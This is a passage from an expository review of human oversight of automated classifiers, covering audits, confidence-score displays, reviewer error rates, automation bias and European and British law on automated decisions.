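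Reviewers may not notice this, because they see only the deferred cases. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer of the uncalibrated classifier sees 50 cases with 20 errors and might conclude that the system for choosing cases works well. The remedy is to also audit a random sample of the confident answers. Among 100 of these, a careful auditor would expect to find about 19 errors from the uncalibrated classifier and about 3 from the calibrated one. Confirming that an error rate is very low takes a larger sample. To be 95% sure that it is below 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 answers and find no errors.

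However, audits only cover past decisions. In fraud work, the correct answer may not be known until weeks later, when a customer disputes a payment. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change, because the records up to today could be the same whether all of today's automatic approvals are right or all are wrong.

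Deng's method makes this assumption explicit. For each range of scores, it takes the error rate in the random audits, then adds a margin for chance and an allowance for change that grows with the average age of the audits. The classifier may decide the cases in that range only if the total stays within a set limit. Suppose the limit is 2%, the audited rate with its margin is 1.2%, and the allowance is 0.1 percentage points a week. If the audits are six weeks old on average, the total is 1.8%, so the classifier may decide. At ten weeks it is 2.2%, so the cases go back to people. The organisation sets the allowance by judgement, and the guarantee no longer holds if the allowance is too small.

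Audits also take up the time that automation is supposed to save. Deng simulated them on three sets of financial data, with the allowance for change set to zero:

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Total reviews, as a share of all cases | Implied share of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% | 13.4% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% | 24.4% |

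The first two figures in each row add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases that the classifier decides. The last column shows the excess. On Elliptic++, more than half of the reviews were audits. With too few audits, it took longer to gather enough evidence to let the classifier decide, but too many increased the workload. A realistic allowance for change would leave fewer cases to the classifier.

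Some confident answers are difficult to audit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that a company may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. A declined purchase won't lead to a dispute that shows whether the classifier was right. To find out how often it turns away honest customers, the company has to investigate a random sample of declined purchases or let a few of them through.

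## How people act on a confidence score

The confidence score used to send a case to a reviewer can also help the reviewer decide it, but the reviewer has to notice the score, believe it, and weigh it against their own judgement. In many experiments, people answer alone, then see the AI's answer with its confidence score and can change their own answer. Researchers can then check whether people change their minds more often when the score is higher.

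### Whether people use the number at all

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. The classifier was right about 12 of them. Participants saw its answer alone, with its raw confidence as a percentage, with a calibrated percentage, or with the calibrated score as a frequency. In the frequency version, for a score of 72%, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

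The table covers cases in which the person and the classifier disagreed at first.

| Display | Did people switch to the AI's answer more often at higher confidence? | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No score | No (p = .616) | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | No (p = .968) | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | No (p = .796) | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes (p < .001) | 12 of 21 |

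People who saw percentages apparently ignored them or didn't know how to use them. Only showing the score as a frequency made people's decisions follow it, and even then they often adopted wrong answers. Following the score more closely couldn't have prevented all of these mistakes, because the classifier's raw confidence in its three errors was 94%, 82% and 64%.

The frequency version also affected how sure people were of their own answers. When a participant and the classifier agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points without a score and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. This could matter for review, since a reviewer who shares the classifier's mistake has little reason to look again. However, people may have become more cautious because they misread the wording. The 51 comes from applying the score twice (roughly 72% of 72),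 and a hurried reader could take it to mean the answer has a 51% chance of being right.

The study is weak evidence against calibration. Only about a dozen people used each display, and calibration changed the scores by an average of 8 points, which Cao and colleagues suggest may have been too little to affect behaviour.

### People follow high scores, right or wrong

Simple labels have a clearer effect. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. A simulated AI suggested the right answer to ten of them. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% without help. Each suggestion was labelled high, medium or low confidence.

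Fregosi and colleagues call a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration, which can only be measured over many answers. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the eight calibrated suggestions, but by only 2 points after the seven miscalibrated ones.

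The paper reports people's responses as odds, which the table converts to percentages. For example, odds of 0.46 mean that 46 people abandoned a right answer for every 100 who kept it, so 32% abandoned it.

| First answer and AI's suggestion | What people did | AI's confidence high | AI's confidence low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Abandoned the right answer | 32% | 12% |
| Person wrong, AI right | Still gave a wrong answer | 35% | 86% |

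When the AI showed low confidence in right answers, people lost most of the benefit of its help. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) also found that underconfident scores led people to disregard advice, so their accuracy improved less.

Almost all of these results could be explained by people following suggestions with high confidence and ignoring those with low confidence. This habit helps them if the high labels are on the right answers, but it doesn't require them to recognise a misleading label. Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed whether the labels were calibrated, because they rated calibrated suggestions as more useful. But the ratings were close (2.21 and 2.09 out of 4), and people can often check the answer to a logic puzzle once they see it. Ratings differed more by label, averaging 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87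 for low. Different puzzles also carried different labels, so some of the effects may come from the puzzles.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Even people who read a percentage carefully may not give it the weight it deserves. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone handled 20 cases, saw the true outcome after each, and rated their trust in the model.

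Some participants saw uncalibrated scores and others saw scores calibrated by isotonic regression. Two more groups saw either kind of score with a further correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky decisions. According to this theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A common formula for the weight is

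w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. For a displayed probability of 91%, p^γ is 0.935 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.181. Their sum, raised to the power 1/γ, is 1.167, and 0.935/1.167 is 0.80. People should therefore act on a displayed 91% as if it were 80%. To make them give an 80% chance its proper weight, the system should display 91%. (The formula has no simple inverse, and the approximation in the paper gives about 94% here.)

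In the rain and loan tasks, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely when scores were both calibrated and corrected than with either kind of uncorrected score. Calibration alone barely changed the average correlation between predictions and decisions, which rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Stated trust did not differ significantly between any of these scores, and was lowest in a control group that saw similar probabilities with random outcomes. An organisation that only asks users how much they trust a classifier could therefore miss a change in how they act on it.

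A higher correlation does not mean better decisions. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30% may be acting sensibly, but their ratings will correlate less with the forecast than those of someone who becomes steadily more willing to cancel. The loan decisions had a right answer, but Nizri and colleagues evaluated only trust and correlation. They acknowledge that their γ is a general estimate, not fitted to rain forecasts or loans.

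### Inflating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, learned a correction from people's behaviour instead of taking one from theory. They collected answers from 246 people to questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm or incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, then saw advice on the same slider and could move their mark, which they did about half the time. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

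Vodrahalli and colleagues trained networks to predict when people would respond to advice and how far they would move their answers. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate, while leaving the recommended answer the same. The change multiplies the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one number, α, and adds another, β. If both are 1, for example, the log-odds of a 60% score rise from 0.41 to 1.41, so the display shows 80%, and no advice would appear with less than 73% confidence.

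In a new experiment with 50 US participants per task, those who saw the inflated scores improved more on nearly all the tasks. When the experiment was repeated with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings, 1.7 points higher for cities, and 5.2 points higher overall. The benefit was largest in the tasks where the advice was most accurate.

Most people did worse than the advice, so they gained by following it more often. Reviewers are different because their job is to find the classifier's errors. In the puzzle experiment, people were much more likely to give up a right answer when the AI's wrong suggestion came with high confidence. Inflated scores could therefore help people who know less than the classifier but harm those who are supposed to correct it.

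Another objection to the method is that the scores it shows no longer match how often the answers are right. If the system shows 80% for answers that are right 60% of the time, a doctor who uses the figure to decide whether to order another test will order too few. The prospect-theory correction has the same problem. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use yet. They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so nobody could discover that the scores were too high.

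It may be possible to adapt confidence scores to the people who use them while keeping the scores accurate. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a card game in which 703 people received help from an AI. They did better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Multicalibration, which here means calibrating the scores separately at different levels of the person's own confidence, improved both alignment and results. A score of 70% should then be right about 70% of the time whether the person feels sure or unsure. But this adjustment requires a measure of the person's confidence, so a reviewer would probably have to judge each case before seeing the score.

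### What a few confident errors do

People who discover that high confidence scores can be wrong may stop using the scores well, even after the scores are reliable again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 answers with confidence scores, said whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions were about invented facts, so participants had little to go on except the score.

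One group saw the same pattern of confidence scores throughout. Another group saw the normal pattern for ten questions, then five wrong answers with scores of 70–100%, then 45 more questions with the normal pattern. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the first, and correctly judged 78% of answers, compared with 89%. Seeing five right answers with low scores also reduced bets, but by less.

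A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Later earnings per question | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 72% | 84% |

After people saw nine confident errors, their judgements eventually recovered much of their accuracy, but their bets rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who saw no such errors. Bets fell on both mathematics and trivia questions, even when all the confident errors were in just one of those subjects.

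Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system. But participants were betting on their own judgement and could bet 10 cents that the system was wrong, so lower bets may mean that they felt less able to tell when it was right. In the normal pattern, wrong answers never scored above 55%, so a high score reliably meant a right answer until the confident errors appeared. The normal scores averaged about 57% for a system that was right 70% of the time, so they were not strictly calibrated. People still did well with them because they could use the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones.

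The results don't contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study how people's reactions change over time. Inflated scores might improve decisions at first but make them worse once users have seen enough errors with high confidence scores.

### Learning what a score means

Experience can also teach people to correct for a misleading score. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were told immediately whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of score.

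| Kind of score | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident scores, the best strategy was to accept answers scored above about 75% instead of 50%, and most people learned to do something like this. People had much more trouble with reversed scores. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of those who saw them still got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

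Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the score.

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its score. The starting values were about 0.60 and 0.69, so people initially treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and a score of 90% as 89%. If an answer with a score of 90% turns out to be wrong, both b and w fall. Lowering b is enough to correct for general overconfidence, but if the scores are reversed, w has to become negative, so people have to give up the belief that higher confidence is a good sign.

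People learned this quickly because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If a classifier gives its right and wrong answers the same score, people can only learn from feedback to ignore the score. Subtler errors in the scores also take longer to discover. Over 20 cases, the number in the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, people who see a score of 90% expect two errors. If accuracy is really 80%, they will see about four, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

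To weigh a score against their own judgement, people also need to know how reliable that judgement is. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a 94% accurate network, and then worked without it. Some saw the network's original scores, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Others saw recalibrated scores or only its answers. Participants' accuracy rose by about 3–4 percentage points in every group, but only the cautious scores improved the calibration of their estimates, mainly by making them less extreme. Such scores may be useful for training reviewers, but during review they could lead people to reject correct answers.

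### Choosing a display

A confidence display is most likely to help if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, reviewers have time to read them, and reviewers find out which answers were right. An organisation should check how well the scores separate answers on the cases that reviewers actually see. If only cases below 85% confidence go to a person, their scores are closer together and may be of little help in finding the wrong answers. Recalibration is unlikely to fix this because it barely changes the order of the cases. If the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, hiding the scores may be better, since people tend to follow high scores anyway.

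The format of a confidence score should depend on how much time people have for each case. Someone with one second per picture can use a green or yellow border but not a sentence about 100 similar cases, though the border shows less detail. A doctor with several minutes could use the sentence, ideally in a simpler form than the one Cao and colleagues tested. None of these experiments compared colours, words and percentages under time pressure, so this advice rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence.

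The organisation can use audited cases to give reviewers feedback. A reviewer could practise on a few hundred of them and learn the correct answer after each one. The display could also show how often the classifier has been right at similar scores, such as "of the last 200 answers in this range, 164 were right". Reviewers would then have a frequency they can understand and would not need to trust the classifier's own estimate, provided that the audited cases resemble the ones they are reviewing.

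## Whether reviewers catch the classifier's errors

A reviewer who reads confidence scores sensibly can still overlook wrong answers and replace right ones. Checking a classifier is a detection task with four outcomes. If the answer is wrong, the reviewer either overrides it (a hit) or lets it stand (a miss). If the answer is right, the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it (a false override). An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overlook false overrides, which can do more damage than the hits prevent.

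### When review raises accuracy

With only two categories, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overriding a right answer always produces an error. Review therefore raises accuracy if

hit rate × error rate > false-override rate × (1 − error rate).

The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils. The table shows both for a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and overrides 5% of right answers, when reviewing a classifier that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and when reviewing the 400 low-confidence cases from the earlier deferral example.

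| | 1,000 cases, 2% wrong | 400 deferred cases, 45% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 20 | 180 |
| Errors fixed | 14 | 126 |
| Errors created | 49 | 11 |
| Errors after review | 55 | 65 |

Review lowers accuracy on the 1,000 cases from 98% to 94.5%, but the same reviewer, performing equally well, removes almost two thirds of the errors among the deferred cases.

Review fixes as many errors as it creates when the classifier's error rate equals the reviewer's false-override rate divided by the sum of that rate and the share of errors the reviewer corrects. For this reviewer, that is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. In the deferral example, the calibrated classifier's 600 confident answers had an error rate of 3.3%, so sending them to this reviewer as well would fix 14 errors and create 29. For review to reduce errors on the classifier with 20 errors in 1,000, the reviewer would have to override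 fewer than 1.4% of correct answers.

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If a classifier marks 1,000 scans as clear and 20 of them show a tumour, the reviewer finds 14 of the tumours and recalls 49 healthy patients for another test. A hospital may well accept those extra tests to find the tumours. With more than two categories, review fixes fewer errors because the reviewer also has to choose the right replacement.

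Requiring a second reviewer to agree before an override takes effect can help. Suppose this reviewer judges the 63 overridden cases independently, with the same hit and false-override rates as the first. They would confirm about 10 of the 14 fixes but only 2 or 3 of the 49 mistakes, so review would remove a net 7 or so errors instead of adding a net 35. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because the same confusing cases tend to mislead both reviewers.

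### How hit rates vary with the kind of error

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured misses and false overrides among 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and built in the errors, but participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures.

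Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong class of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which figures counted. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity, and 79% of participants wrongly overrode it. A second reviewer from the same group would probably have overridden it too.

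Some errors are also harder to catch because the classifier is good. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces selected with four commercial face recognition algorithms. These algorithms score how similar two faces are and report a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the people in those that remain look more alike.

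Reviewers recognised about 91% of the false matches that a lenient threshold would let through, but only 79% of those that would pass a strict one. They accepted 67% of true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. At these rates, reviewing the algorithm's matches would improve accuracy only if more than about 27% of them were false at the lenient threshold, or 29% at the strict one. In real systems, the share of false matches is far lower. For example, if one traveller in 1,000 carried someone else's passport and the algorithm wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of those, about one accepted traveller in a million would be an impostor.

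The figure for true matches probably overstates the problem, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the true matches with the lowest scores above the thresholds. Three-quarters of the pairs also showed different people, which may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different" than a border officer would be. The reviewers also did not see the algorithm's decision. At the strict setting, the share of false matches they missed varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were similarly accurate. An organisation choosing between two classifiers should therefore also test how well people catch each one's errors.

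### What the reviewer knows that the model doesn't

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova used the student forecasts from the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues to test whether people correct the right cases. They offered 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, forecasts from either a statistical model or another person. Participants knew both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the forecasts unchanged, and the other could adjust them.

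People in the group that couldn't adjust anything chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Those in the group that could adjust chose it 7 percentage points more often, a statistically significant difference (p = .01). However, people in the second group also knew they would get their chosen source only 60% of the time, so adjustment was not the only difference between the groups.

The adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without (p = .04). Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, so they weren't simply approving them. But they changed only 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones (p = .02). Their changes to forecasts with large errors were also smaller (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3).

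If we loosely count the large errors as wrong answers and the rest as right ones, the hit rate was lower than the false-override rate. Participants would have done better by picking which forecasts to change at random. One likely reason is that they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model and never learned the true result, so they could not tell from the profile when a student had done much better than it suggested.

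Professionals with more information did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The study concerns a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a statistical tool had given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. The county then discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed scores that were too high or too low.

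De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations gave some support to these choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

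Workers were less selective with scores that were too high. The tool marked some of the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They still declined to investigate 43% of the calls marked by mistake, but this was only moderately higher than the 34% they declined among all marked calls.

These results don't show that workers noticed the faulty scores, because workers who ignored the scores and decided from the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. The workers did not ignore the scores completely, though. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls that qualified for mandatory investigation under the recalculated scores, up from 58% before. An "error" here also means a difference from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction.

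De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They had heard the call, which the tool had not used. They had access to the administrative records, where the correct data still appeared, and time to check them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage that newer colleagues may lack. The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show which of these mattered most.

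### Why reviewers miss errors they could catch

Even a reviewer with enough knowledge and information can miss an error. Automation bias, the rarity of errors, time pressure and fatigue can each cause this, and they need different remedies.

Automation bias means accepting an automated answer without checking it enough to catch errors. A doctor may overlook a fracture because the software didn't flag it, or order treatment because the software wrongly recommended it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

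Among the studies covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found evidence of this bias and four did not. The evidence was weaker or absent where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. The survey suggests that many of the other participants had little reason to check properly. But in the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small (£0.75) or seemed too hard to win. In the same experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

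Reviewers can miss rare errors even if they don't think highly of the machine. Someone who has just approved 49 correct answers has little reason to examine the fiftieth closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a subtle defect. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and an agent's work differs from a classifier's label, but the result suggests that an error makes people more alert only briefly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, with a better AI than with a deliberately imperfect one.

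Time pressure can stop a reviewer from checking at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on automated advice. In the emissions experiment, which had no time limit, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. However, in an analysis that accounted for other differences between participants, slower people were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also made more false overrides.

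The effort of making a correction also matters. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that extra effort discourages correction, but these participants also overrode fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who only had to say that a figure was wrong, and this small difference disappeared in the fuller analysis.

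Fatigue should lower reviewers' hit rate over a shift. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) lists fatigue among the causes of human omissions, separately from over-reliance on AI. Fatigue is difficult to study in short experiments, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task of ten tables may have been too short to reveal it.

An organisation can find out which cause matters most by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers catch more errors when they can't see the classifier's answer, automation bias is a likely cause. If they catch more when errors are frequent, the cause is more likely to be rarity. Improvement when they have longer for each case suggests time pressure, and better results at the start of a shift suggest fatigue.

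### Judging before seeing the answer

One way to counter automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the classifier's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with invented criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

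Half the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The others did the same two steps in reverse order. The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, of which the AI got three wrong. The table covers only the cases with a wrong rating.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgement correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
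| Experiment 1: correct when confirming or changing the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 2: correct in all three cases when confirming or changing the rating | 31.3% | 29.5% |

People who judged before seeing the wrong rating made far better initial judgements, but most of this advantage disappeared once they saw it. The remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = .256 and p = .765).

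In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's wrong rating. Another 32 settled on "medium", which counted as incorrect because the statements were clear. They seem to have treated the AI's rating as a reason for doubt and compromised. A reviewer choosing between two labels can't compromise, so the experiment doesn't show which label these people would have chosen.

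Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with better results. In one, people who judged first made more accurate predictions about defendants awaiting trial. In the other, which involved identifying ingredients, those who judged first followed the AI less often when it was wrong. Judging first may therefore work for some tasks, but an organisation can't rely on reviewers to stand by a correct first judgement.

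A review system could record the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's rating and send any disagreement between the two to another person, much as Agudo and colleagues propose. In the first experiment, this would have preserved the 66.2% of judgements that were correct before the AI's rating appeared. But the reviewer has to work through every case from the beginning, so the classifier saves less time.

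### Teams of people and machines compared with either alone

Most experiments on people working with AI find that the AI helps them, but fewer find that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

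*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that human-AI teams outperformed the better partner when that partner was the human (g = 0.46) and fell short when it was the AI (g = −0.54). The break-even condition suggests that teams fall short in the second case because a classifier much more accurate than its reviewer leaves few errors to fix and many correct answers that the reviewer could wrongly change.

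In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same overall pattern for more recent AI, using 420 papers on generative systems such as chatbots and image generators. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Dividing the labour, such as by giving the human and the AI different parts of a task, was associated with better results. The analysis excludes simple classifiers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

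An organisation can't tell from these averages whether it should use reviewers, because they combine many tasks and ways of working, and few of the experiments resemble a system that sends only selected cases to a person. The averages do show that an organisation should compare the reviewed decisions with both the classifier's own decisions and those people would make without the classifier.

### Explanations and feedback

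An explanation might help a reviewer see why an answer is wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no clear difference to how teams compared with the better partner. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments to see whether outcome feedback, which means showing participants the correct answer after each case, made a difference.

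| Explanations given | Results | Team compared with the better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. With feedback, the estimated effect of explanations is positive, but it rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

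This is plausible, but none of the 74 reanalysed papers reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Only ten papers included feedback, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Reviewers who check thousands of cases a year have much more opportunity to learn, if someone tells them which answers were right.

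### Planting known errors

An organisation can't work out the share of errors its reviewers catch from ordinary work, because it doesn't know which errors they missed. It can estimate that share by secretly adding cases with answers it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends doing this regularly, both to measure how well reviewers work and to keep them in the habit of checking, but does not test whether they then catch more errors.

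When real errors are rare, planting errors gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 70% of 20 errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 61–79%. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the emissions experiment, someone who planted only confused digits would have measured a hit rate of 82% and not seen that reviewers caught 31% of the errors that required knowledge of the rules. The organisation also has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

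*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the classifier with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a classifier with a known error rate isn't catching any of its errors. Agudo and colleagues cite research in which officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk reoffended. This suggests that the officials checked too little, but doesn't prove it, because a prisoner can be at high risk compared with others and still be unlikely to reoffend.

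A higher override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are checking well either. The reviewer in the example at the start of this section overrides 63 of 1,000 answers, about three times the number that are wrong, and 49 of those overrides are mistakes. An organisation therefore also needs to test reviewers on classifier answers it knows are right.

False overrides matter even more if planted errors make reviewers suspicious. If the classifier gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, raising the share of correct decisions that reviewers override from 5% to 6% adds about ten errors. To offset these, the share of classifier errors that reviewers catch would have to rise by 49 percentage points, which is impossible for a reviewer who already catches 70%.

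## What law and organisations must provide for human review to work

A reviewer who spots a classifier's mistake still needs permission to change the answer, time to check it, and information beyond the classifier's output. European and British law requires some of this through two kinds of rule. One lets people affected by a decision ask for a human to review it. The other requires organisations to assign people to monitor the system, whether or not anyone complains. An organisation can satisfy one and neglect the other. For example, a bank may have staff monitoring its loan classifier all day but give refused applicants no way to reach them.

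### The right to ask for a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

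Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on everything. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

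The judgment doesn't define "strongly" with a figure, and how often staff agree with a score isn't enough on its own to show whether the term applies. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 98% of cases, and someone who approves everything unread agrees in 100%. A court or regulator would need to know what the reviewer looked at and what happened when the classifier was wrong.

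The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum power to override, but the government can issue regulations on which cases count as meaningful human involvement. The Act permits more automated decisions than the EU rule but keeps the right to human intervention for significant ones.

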